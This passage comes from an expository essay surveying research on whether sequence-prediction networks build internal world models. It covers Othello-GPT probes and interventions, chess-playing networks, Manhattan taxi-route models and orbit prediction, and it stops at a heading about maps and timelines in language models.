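A child cannot check for herself that the Earth is round, that germs cause colds or that she was born on a Tuesday. She believes these things because people told her. Tenenbaum himself says that language provides the basis for almost everything we know beyond our direct experience, and Farrell and colleagues call the ability to learn from others arguably the secret of our species' success. Gopnik can reply that children are good at both imitation and innovation. But that reply distinguishes children from language models only by what children find out for themselves, a small part of what a ten-year-old knows.

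Some of what children seem to work out for themselves may also be inherited. Infants expect hidden objects to persist long before they understand words, so nobody told them this. If Spelke is right about core knowledge, evolution supplied the expectation. Children would then, like language models, start with a model they did not build, though theirs would come from genes rather than writing.

A child can still test much of what people tell her. If her father says that cups break, she can drop a plastic one. A model trained on text alone can only compare sentences with other sentences. This is a limitation, but a smaller one than it sounds. Historians cannot observe the events they study, but they still learn a lot by comparing documents, including things none of the writers knew.

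Farrell and colleagues think that models might reveal patterns in human writing that no single person could see. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a record contains only what people have already worked out. Suppose that a hundred travellers each write down how long it took them to walk between two towns. None of them knows the layout of the whole region, but with enough pairs of towns, someone could work it out from their notes, apart from which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image.

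## Board games: does predicting moves build a picture of the board?

The record of a board game is a little like the travellers' notes. It lists the moves and never describes the board, but anyone who knows the rules can work out from it where every piece stands. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether Othello-GPT, a network given only such records, without the rules or the board, works this out too.

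Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the idea with a crow outside a window that hears two people call out their moves but cannot see the board. If the crow began to call out moves itself, nearly all of them legal, it would be hard to believe it was only repeating familiar sounds.

### Why a list of moves hides the board

Othello uses an eight-by-eight board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap any discs misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

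The flips make the record hard to interpret. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White plays C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. Black plays D6, which traps D5 between D4 and D6 and turns it black again. The record is "C5, C6, D6", and D5 does not appear in it, although the disc there has changed colour three times. Black's move to D6 was legal only because D5 had just turned white, so a network that did not track the flips would have had no good basis for predicting it.

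### What Othello-GPT learned

Each token in the training text stands for one of the 60 squares that players can fill. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. The main training set contained 20 million games in which a computer chose each move at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions from new games, down from 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on games that never opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised sequences of moves.

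They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, against about 27 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares at the seventh of the eight layers. Such probes can sometimes compute an answer by themselves, but on the untrained network they were wrong on about 26 per cent, so the trained network must have done most of the computation. The probes' weights for the 64 squares also formed a rough grid.

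Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing its activity. In the example above, suppose the record reads "C5, C6" and the network's activity is changed so that the probe reads D5 as black instead of white. If the network relies on this part of its activity, it should stop predicting D6, even though the record has not changed. The researchers ran 2,000 such tests, half of them on boards that no legal game could produce. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. Without the edit, the network made an average of about 2.6 errors per position. With the edit, the average was 0.12 on possible boards and 0.06 on impossible ones.

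The impossible boards are the most convincing evidence, because the model could not have taken its answers from a stored game. When the researchers changed a disc in one layer, the next layer could restore it because it still had access to the earlier moves, so they edited five layers in a row.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes' poor results were puzzling, since researchers can usually read simple features from a network with a weighted sum. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is therefore "mine" before Black's move and "yours" before White's. The earlier probes did poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white.

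A linear probe trained to label each square as mine, yours or empty was 99.6 per cent accurate on the same network, while one trained to label squares as black, white or empty was about 75 per cent accurate. Working out whether a disc is black from whether it is "mine" also requires knowing whose turn it is. A weighted sum cannot combine the two facts in this way, which explains why Li and colleagues needed a probe with a hidden layer.

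This encoding suits the task because a legal move always traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so the rule is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found that some parts of the network gathered information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

The discovery made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single direction to the activity at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. These edits are the strongest evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board.

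*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer network can play Othello and linearly encodes some information about the board, and that deeper networks generally encode it better.

### How much of the score comes from the move list

An accuracy of 75 per cent sounds like at least some knowledge of the board. Whether it is depends on what a decoder could achieve from the list of moves alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned this comparison into a measure. The floor is the score that a decoder reaches from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share that a probe recovers is

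$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A share of 1 means that the probe reads everything the input could reveal, and a share of 0 that it does no better than the simple features. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg computed floors from three descriptions of the moves, each of which adds to the one above it and none of which simulates a flip:

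| What the decoder receives about a square | Accuracy for black, white or empty |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always answers "empty") | 0.46 |
| Its position and the number of moves so far | 0.62 |
| Also whether it was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 |
| Also whether anybody has ever played there, who, and how long ago | 0.80 |

The last row amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, so its share is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. A decoder that didn't use the network's activations would have done better, so the probe's score is not evidence that the network computes flips.

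When squares are labelled mine, theirs or empty, the baseline scores 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.986. The probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and that gap is due entirely to flips. The original claim therefore holds, but it depends on this relative encoding.

Garg's probe with a hidden layer scored 0.89 for black and white, which recovers 45 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. That is probably an underestimate, because Garg trained the probe on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. Their accuracy of about 98 per cent would recover roughly 90 per cent of the gap, measured from the same floor.

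The result depends on which features the floor includes, and Garg notes that a decoder with rough rules for guessing flips would raise the floor. The method complements the edits. Garg also applied it to published claims about language models, including one about a map of the world, where the spelling of place names alone accounts for part of the score.

### How the network computes the board

A programmer would track an Othello board with a short loop that takes the current board, adds the next disc, flips the discs it traps and repeats. That loop is a forward model. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT has instead learned "a bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each cover a small part of the board.

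*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study behind that argument, traces one of these rules. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A4 is on the edge of the board, and every move must trap at least one disc, so this one quite possibly trapped the discs directly below. If it trapped discs along the edge or on a diagonal instead, the rule gives a wrong answer, which other rules have to outweigh.

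Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron (a single unit in a layer). Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron will be. Trees with at most four questions in a row predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular square playable.

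The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such line. On squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of a move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where that line made the move legal, but in only 8 per cent where a different line did. This suggests the neurons do roughly what their rules describe. But the probability usually stayed above a tenth of its original value, so the network must have other ways to reach the same prediction.

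One good reply to the view that this counts against a world model concerns the network's architecture. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer cannot feed its board back in as the starting point for the next move, so it would need about 60 layers to run the programmer's loop. Any solution that fits into eight layers has to do much of the work in parallel, and may look like a set of separate checks even if together they amount to the correct rule.

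The correct rule is also not very long when written out in full. On an eight-by-eight board, only about a thousand combinations of an empty square, a direction and a number of trapped discs can make a move legal, and the network has more than 16,000 neurons. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules for flips that have this form. Each one applies Othello's own rule to a single line, checking whether a certain number of discs of one colour lie in a certain direction before a disc of the other.

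Both sides seem partly right. The probes read a real representation of the board, and the edits show that the network uses it. But the network has no compact forward model that takes any board and any move and returns the next board. It works out each position again from the whole list of moves, using many rules tied to particular squares. Those rules would not help with the new squares on a ten-by-ten board, where a person who understands flipping could play immediately.

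Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes computing its internal board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods at once.

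### Why it tracks squares that do not matter yet

Many squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced what in training leads a network to track these squares even though it predicts only one move ahead.

If the colour of D5 is irrelevant to the next move but will matter ten moves later, training can still push the network to compute it now, because the later prediction can use what the network computed at this position. The researchers call this pre-caching. Circuit sharing also creates pressure to compute the colour early. The network uses the same weights at every position, so computations it develops for positions where D5 matters also run at positions where it does not.

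Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello network and split each training step into these influences. Circuit sharing contributed most to the network's representation of squares that were irrelevant to the next move, and pre-caching contributed less. As they predicted, probes read these squares less accurately than the relevant ones, which were also under direct pressure from predicting the next move.

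This refines the argument from hidden states, because information that isn't needed to predict the next token is of lower quality. It may also explain why Keyon Vafa and colleagues found Othello networks unreliable at telling apart boards that allow the same next moves.

### Other networks and other rules

Othello-GPT's result could have been a fluke, so Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven existing language models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They concluded that the models learned both to play and to represent the layout of the board. Prior training on ordinary language often gave no advantage, so anything the models had learned from reading about games seemed to matter little.

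Chawla and colleagues trained each network on two games at once. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs flip, and in another, trapped discs disappear from the board. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards in different games. The networks mostly learned one shared representation of the board rather than a separate one for each game. Editing the board in one game with a probe from the other worked almost as well as using that game's own probe.

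Their most striking result comes from a variant with ordinary rules but scrambled names, so the token for one square in the first game stands for a different square in the second. The probes for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set as a whole to match the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes rotated the same way. They could also rotate the network's activity for a game in one notation and get nearly perfect predictions in the other. The network had learned the same structure in both games, regardless of the squares' names.

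In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) asked whether Othello-GPT's activity reflects the rules as well as the state of the board. They fed it games containing three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds.

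The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the network's activity changes from one move to the next and compares this with the normal change in legal games. The detector scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Translating the activity into a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once, raised this to about 75 per cent. Illegal moves are therefore weakly detectable from the network's activity, but nobody has yet shown that the network uses this information.

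Cao and colleagues also found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. The error rate of 0.01 per cent doesn't reflect this because it counts only the single most probable move. Garg found that the top prediction is legal 99.94 per cent of the time overall, but only 98.67 per cent of the time after a player has missed a turn, which the record does not mark.

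### Chess from human games

Random Othello games are unusually clean training data. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games by human players, and it did much worse, with an illegal top move in 5.17 per cent of positions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the data set was too small and turned to chess, where millions of human games are available online. Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million of these games, written as plain strings of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

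The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying games it had seen. A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network. A baseline like Garg's would probably be higher than 74.7 per cent, because chess notation names the piece and the square where it lands, and chess pieces do not change colour.

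Karvonen's edits are therefore better evidence. Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's activity, but not from the record of moves. Without this edit, only about 41 per cent of the network's moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, mostly because the network tried to move it. With the edit, 92 per cent were. The edit also blurred the network's representation of some other pawns, so the network does not represent the pieces entirely separately.

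The network had also learned to represent the players' skill. A probe could classify White as a weak or strong player from the network's activity with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent on an untrained network. When Karvonen started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, the network won only 17 per cent of them. Adding the direction for high skill to the network's activity raised this to 43 per cent. Random moves look like those of bad players, so the network had probably been predicting bad moves to match. This is consistent with Andreas's proposal that a good predictor of text has to model the writer.

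Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, report much less favourable results. They trained 24 chess networks and had each play Black against an opponent that always moved legally but chose whichever move made an illegal reply most probable. None was fully reliable. One network trained on 10 million random games made at least one illegal move in 97 per cent of games against this opponent, compared with 17 per cent when White played the moves to which the network itself gave the highest probability.

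Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose the moves after which the board probe was most wrong. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves. It made the network play an illegal move in only 54 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for an opponent that moved at random against the same network. They concluded that in most of their networks the board that a probe reads plays no causal role in the next move.

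That conclusion may be too strong. They probed the last layer, whereas Karvonen found that the board could be read most clearly from the sixth of 8 layers or the twelfth of 16. By the last layer, a network may have already used the board to choose its move. But their opponent shows that a network can have nearly perfect legal-move rates and probe scores on ordinary games and still fail when an opponent searches for its weaknesses.

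### What carries over to ordinary text

The most important result of this work is that a network trained to predict the next token can learn to represent a state that never appears in its input, and to use that representation. This refutes the claim that such training can only yield statistics about which tokens follow which. Nanda drew this conclusion in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, with the caveat "at least in the toy setting of Othello".

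Researchers can miss a representation by looking for the wrong features, as they did at first with the linear board when they looked for black and white. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports that a network trained on solutions to Sudoku puzzles organised its information by rows, columns and boxes, rather than cell by cell as a person would expect. A language model might likewise represent a kitchen in a form that nobody has thought to look for.

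It is much harder to say how likely such representations are in models of ordinary text. An Othello record fully determines the board, which is why Garg could set the ceiling at exactly 1. A story about a glass may leave out whether it is full, just as the lamp texts left out the lamp's colour. The moves in an Othello record are also the events themselves, not someone's report of them.

Training on Othello also puts more pressure on a network to keep track of what has changed than training on text does. Almost every flip in Othello soon affects which moves are legal, so a network that loses track of the board makes worse predictions within a few tokens. In a novel, a glass that a character puts down on page 10 may not matter again until page 200, if at all. All of Othello-GPT's training games use the same board, whereas a language model's training text covers a huge range of objects and places,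 many of which come up only a few times.

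## Taxi routes and orbits: does the learned model hold up under new demands?

A chess network that plays legal moves in almost every ordinary game can still fail against an opponent that searches for its weak spots. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explained how a network can predict the next step almost perfectly and still have a poor model of the game. They proposed stricter tests and tried them on networks that had to navigate Manhattan.

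### A player that ignores the board

Their example is a simplified version of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only rule is that nobody can play in a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that gives each column a probability of one in seven at every move will choose a legal next move on more than 99 per cent of boards. It scores almost perfectly on the usual measure even though it has no information about the board.

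The measure fails because very different boards can allow the same next moves. Suppose column 3 has room for one more disc on one board and for five on another. Both boards allow a move there, so a network that confuses them will look fine until somebody plays in column 3 twice. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence has recovered the game completely. But a network that is right 99 per cent of the time may have recovered almost none of it.

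### Same place, different place

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore judge a network on whole sequences instead of single moves.

Their same-state test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place, such as north then east and east then north. They count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every step a probability above 0.01. They sample 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any of them is not allowed after the other route.

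Their different-state test takes two routes to different places and checks whether the network tells them apart. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are really possible after the first route but not after the second. Let D be the set of continuations that the network allows after the first route and rejects after the second. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D|}{|B|}$$

is the share of the real differences that the network respects. A second score, precision, is the share of the differences drawn by the network that are real. The program that ignores the board passes the same-state test perfectly, because it treats all boards alike, but its recall is zero. A network needs to do well on both tests.

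### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions such as north or southwest. It did not name the intersections along the way, so a network had to infer the taxi's position from the origin and directions.

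The researchers made three kinds of training routes and trained a separate network on each. Two kinds connected the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips: 2.9 million shortest routes, and 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic. The third kind was 91 million random walks through the streets, with each walk's endpoint used as its destination.

By the usual measures, all three networks did well. Nearly 100 per cent of their most probable turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activity more than 90 per cent of the time. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

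In the new tests, the random-walk network passed the same-state test for only half of the places, and the other two networks passed it for 10 per cent or fewer. The scores depend on the threshold for counting a step as allowed. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network passed the same-state test 99 per cent of the time, but its recall on the different-state test fell from 1.00 to 0.11. No threshold gave it good scores on both tests.

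The researchers then drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their program started with the real intersections and followed each route along real streets, adding a false street only when a route took a turn that did not exist. The resulting maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, the researchers altered correct routes at the random-walk network's error rate. The map from the altered routes was much closer to the real one.

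Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with another legal one. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. It fell to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent of turns, and to zero when they replaced half. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half of its turns replaced, and 74 per cent with three quarters replaced. That 74 per cent fell to 51 when the replacement was always the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

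### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues also tested two of the Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. A detour in Othello replaces the network's move with another legal move. The table compares the Othello networks with the taxi networks.

| Training data | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall | Valid routes or games with 10% random detours |
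|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random taxi walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The network trained on random Othello games passed every test, so text prediction can produce a model that holds up under new demands. The network trained on championship games failed almost completely, although it also played legal games when nobody interfered.

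Random data probably helps because it includes situations that purposeful behaviour avoids. Drivers on the shortest route never loop back, and champions rarely make terrible moves. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from. In the taxi study, though, the routes with traffic contained about 14 times as much text as the shortest routes, and the network trained on them did no better. Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity. Ordinary writing is probably closer to championship play than to random moves, since people mostly write about what they find worth mentioning.

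Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models. They gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring only 0.21 on the same-state test.

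### An accurate map inside the network

The garbled maps were reconstructed from the networks' routes, not from their internal activity. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*).

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the network's activity over many rides and subtracted the overall average. The result was a direction in the activity, which served as that intersection's code. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the code that best matched the current activity correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time.

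They then ran 200 tests in which the taxi was one turn from its destination. In each test, they replaced the network's code for the taxi's intersection with the code for another intersection, which was also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of tests. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8 per cent of tests when they added the code for a random intersection. These results show that the network uses its map to choose turns.

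The network also represents how a turn changes the taxi's position. When the researchers inserted the code for an intersection and then a turn, the code that grew most was the correct next intersection, out of more than 4,500, for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 stretches of street. The network keeps a running estimate of where the taxi is, whereas Othello-GPT works out each board again from the whole list of moves. On rides of about 30 turns, removing the position codes from earlier steps cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the record of the turns hardly changed it. So this network has a state representation and something close to a forward model.

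A separate part of the network's activity, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. After they removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the network reached distant destinations only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent.

### How the taxi gets lost

The network can have a good map and still make illegal turns because its codes for different intersections overlap. The activity at each step consists of 1,600 numbers, but the codes for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. At most 244 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so many of the codes must overlap. The angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, so when the network activates one intersection strongly, it also activates another about two thirds as strongly.

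This arrangement works as long as the correct intersection stays the most active. If its signal weakens, or random activity in the same dimensions grows, a wrong intersection can become more active. The network then tends to favour turns that are legal at that intersection.

Many of these errors do no harm. Intersections with the same exits tend to have similar codes, so the network is most likely to confuse places where the same turns are legal. If it mistakes one corner that allows turns north and east for another that does too, its next turn will still be legal. It can then use the positions from earlier steps to work out its correct position.

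Serious errors happen mostly on unusual routes. Typical training rides started 9 turns from their destination, while the rides behind the garbled map started 32 turns away. The position signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. This situation made up 0.1 per cent of steps in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the test rides, but it accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the map.

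In just over half of the illegal turns, a wrong intersection had become the most active. In another quarter, the correct one was still the most active, but the activity of other intersections led to an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the stray activity from the position codes, the probability of illegal turns fell by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure, which supports their explanation.

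The same problem affects the same-state test. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, including the 94 that failed, the network had the taxi at the correct shared intersection after both routes. The failures came later, as the network continued the ride. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore measured how difficult the rest of the ride was, as well as whether the network recognised that two routes had reached the same place.

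### What the reanalysis leaves standing

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". This was wrong for the random-walk network. Its routes were misleading evidence about its map because they also depended on how it tracked its position, which it did unreliably.

However, the conclusion still holds for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on routes with traffic. Their position edits worked for similarly few intersections. A trained probe read the taxi's position from the shortest-route network with 92 per cent accuracy, but editing the activity along the probe's directions redirected the taxi only about 20 per cent of the time, so the network made little use of that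 information. Both networks had a working goal compass, which may be how they found good routes with a poor map.

The random-walk network is unreliable on unusual routes, even if it contains a map and fails because it loses its place. When the researchers strengthened the correct position code after every turn, legal rides rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but successful rides with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, and the same-state score from 0.52 to 0.69.

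Better training improves these results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues found that the original random-walk network had stopped training too early. They trained a smaller network on the same walks for six passes through the data instead of one, and 85 per cent of its routes stayed valid when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Training another network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised the share of valid routes to 95 per cent and the same-state score from 0.65 to 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues later found that this network also represented the connections between intersections best. Predicting its own next state trains a forward model directly, but it goes beyond ordinary text prediction.

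### Learning a new task from a few examples

A good model of the world should also help with new tasks. Someone who has learned a city's layout by driving can quickly learn which areas flood, because nearby places tend to flood together. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained to predict sequences gain this kind of advantage.

A few examples never determine a general rule, so every learner has to fill the gaps, and its inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in a particular way. If a network has learned to represent games by their Othello boards, it should treat two games that have reached the same board alike when it learns a new task. To test this, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on the new task, using 100 labelled games. They then checked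 whether the network gave new games that reached the same board the same label, and whether it distinguished games that reached different boards. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

They also used a much simpler world, which Vafa compares to a row of lily pads with a frog on it in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). The frog calls out whether it is jumping left, jumping right or staying put, and a listener has to work out which pad it is on. Networks did well with two or three pads, but their scores dropped as the row grew longer.

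The trained transformer did poorly on Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an identical network that had never seen Othello before the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. This is surprising because networks trained on random Othello games did so well on the earlier tests. Those tests checked which moves a network allowed, whereas this one checks how it uses what it knows to learn something else.

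The score for telling boards apart may also be too strict. A learner scores higher by treating any two different boards as unrelated, but one that understood the game might reasonably expect similar boards to have similar labels. Earlier training on Othello helped a lot on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a board had more black or white discs, the transformer with Othello training was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without it.

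The networks also tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that networks represent squares less accurately when those squares don't affect the next move. But Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping by legal turns in a network with an accurate map, so the grouping alone does not show that a network lacks a model of the state.

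### Planets without gravity

For a harder test, Vafa and colleagues turned to the motion of planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

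The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were excellent, with a one-step mean squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed each planet stays where it is. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true forces at 1 per cent of the data points from our solar system. Its force predictions for the remaining points were poor.

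The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. On five samples, the program found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same program found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that changed with the task rather than a single law.

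The test seems unfair in one respect, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and so cannot be inferred from its positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied within each system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula for its predictions was still wrong, although the force in it did fall with distance.

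They also gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five systems, with ten true force values for each, but didn't tell the models that the values were forces. The models' training text must have covered Newton's law many times, but most of their predictions were poor. The experiment was small, and newer models have since replaced these three, but it suggests that a model may know a law from text without recognising where it applies.

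### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the planets' positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Othello-GPT also started with no information about which squares were neighbours, but it had only 60 to arrange. Liu and colleagues found that the orbit network had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a few fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned a force that depends on distance.

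They then trained networks on a simplified version of the problem that used plain numbers instead of tokens. Small errors now built up as the network continued an orbit, sometimes sending the planet into the sun. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training largely solved this.

The networks predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see. Newton's law needs only the last two. If the planet's position is **r** and the time between steps is Δt, then approximately

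$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. When a network saw only two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it saw 100 positions, the results were reversed.

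The networks given 100 positions also predicted more accurately over long stretches, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two. Better prediction therefore led to Kepler's model, not to Newton's more general one. This seriously weakens the argument that training for better prediction must lead a network to the underlying causes. Language models can also draw on very long stretches of text, so training may do little to make them learn a compact rule for how one state leads to the next.

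The evidence that the network uses Newtonian mechanics is weaker than the probe scores suggest. In this simplified setting, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives directly. The researchers also did not test whether changing the encoded force changed the predictions.

Vafa told MIT that humans go from good predictions to world models "all the time." To illustrate the difference, he cites Newton's step beyond Kepler and Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which came after centuries of successful animal and plant breeding. Those were rare achievements by scientists who could build on other people's records. Neither of Vafa's studies gave people the same taxi routes or orbits, so we don't know how an ordinary adult, let alone a child, would do on these tests.

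## Places and dates: do language models contain a map and a timeline?

The taxi networks were trained only on routes, so a street map was the obvious thing to look for in them. Language models learn geography as a by-product of predicting text. Ordinary writing often mentions towns but rarely gives their latitude and longitude, so researchers have asked whether these models end up with anything like a map.

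### Reading coordinates from a name

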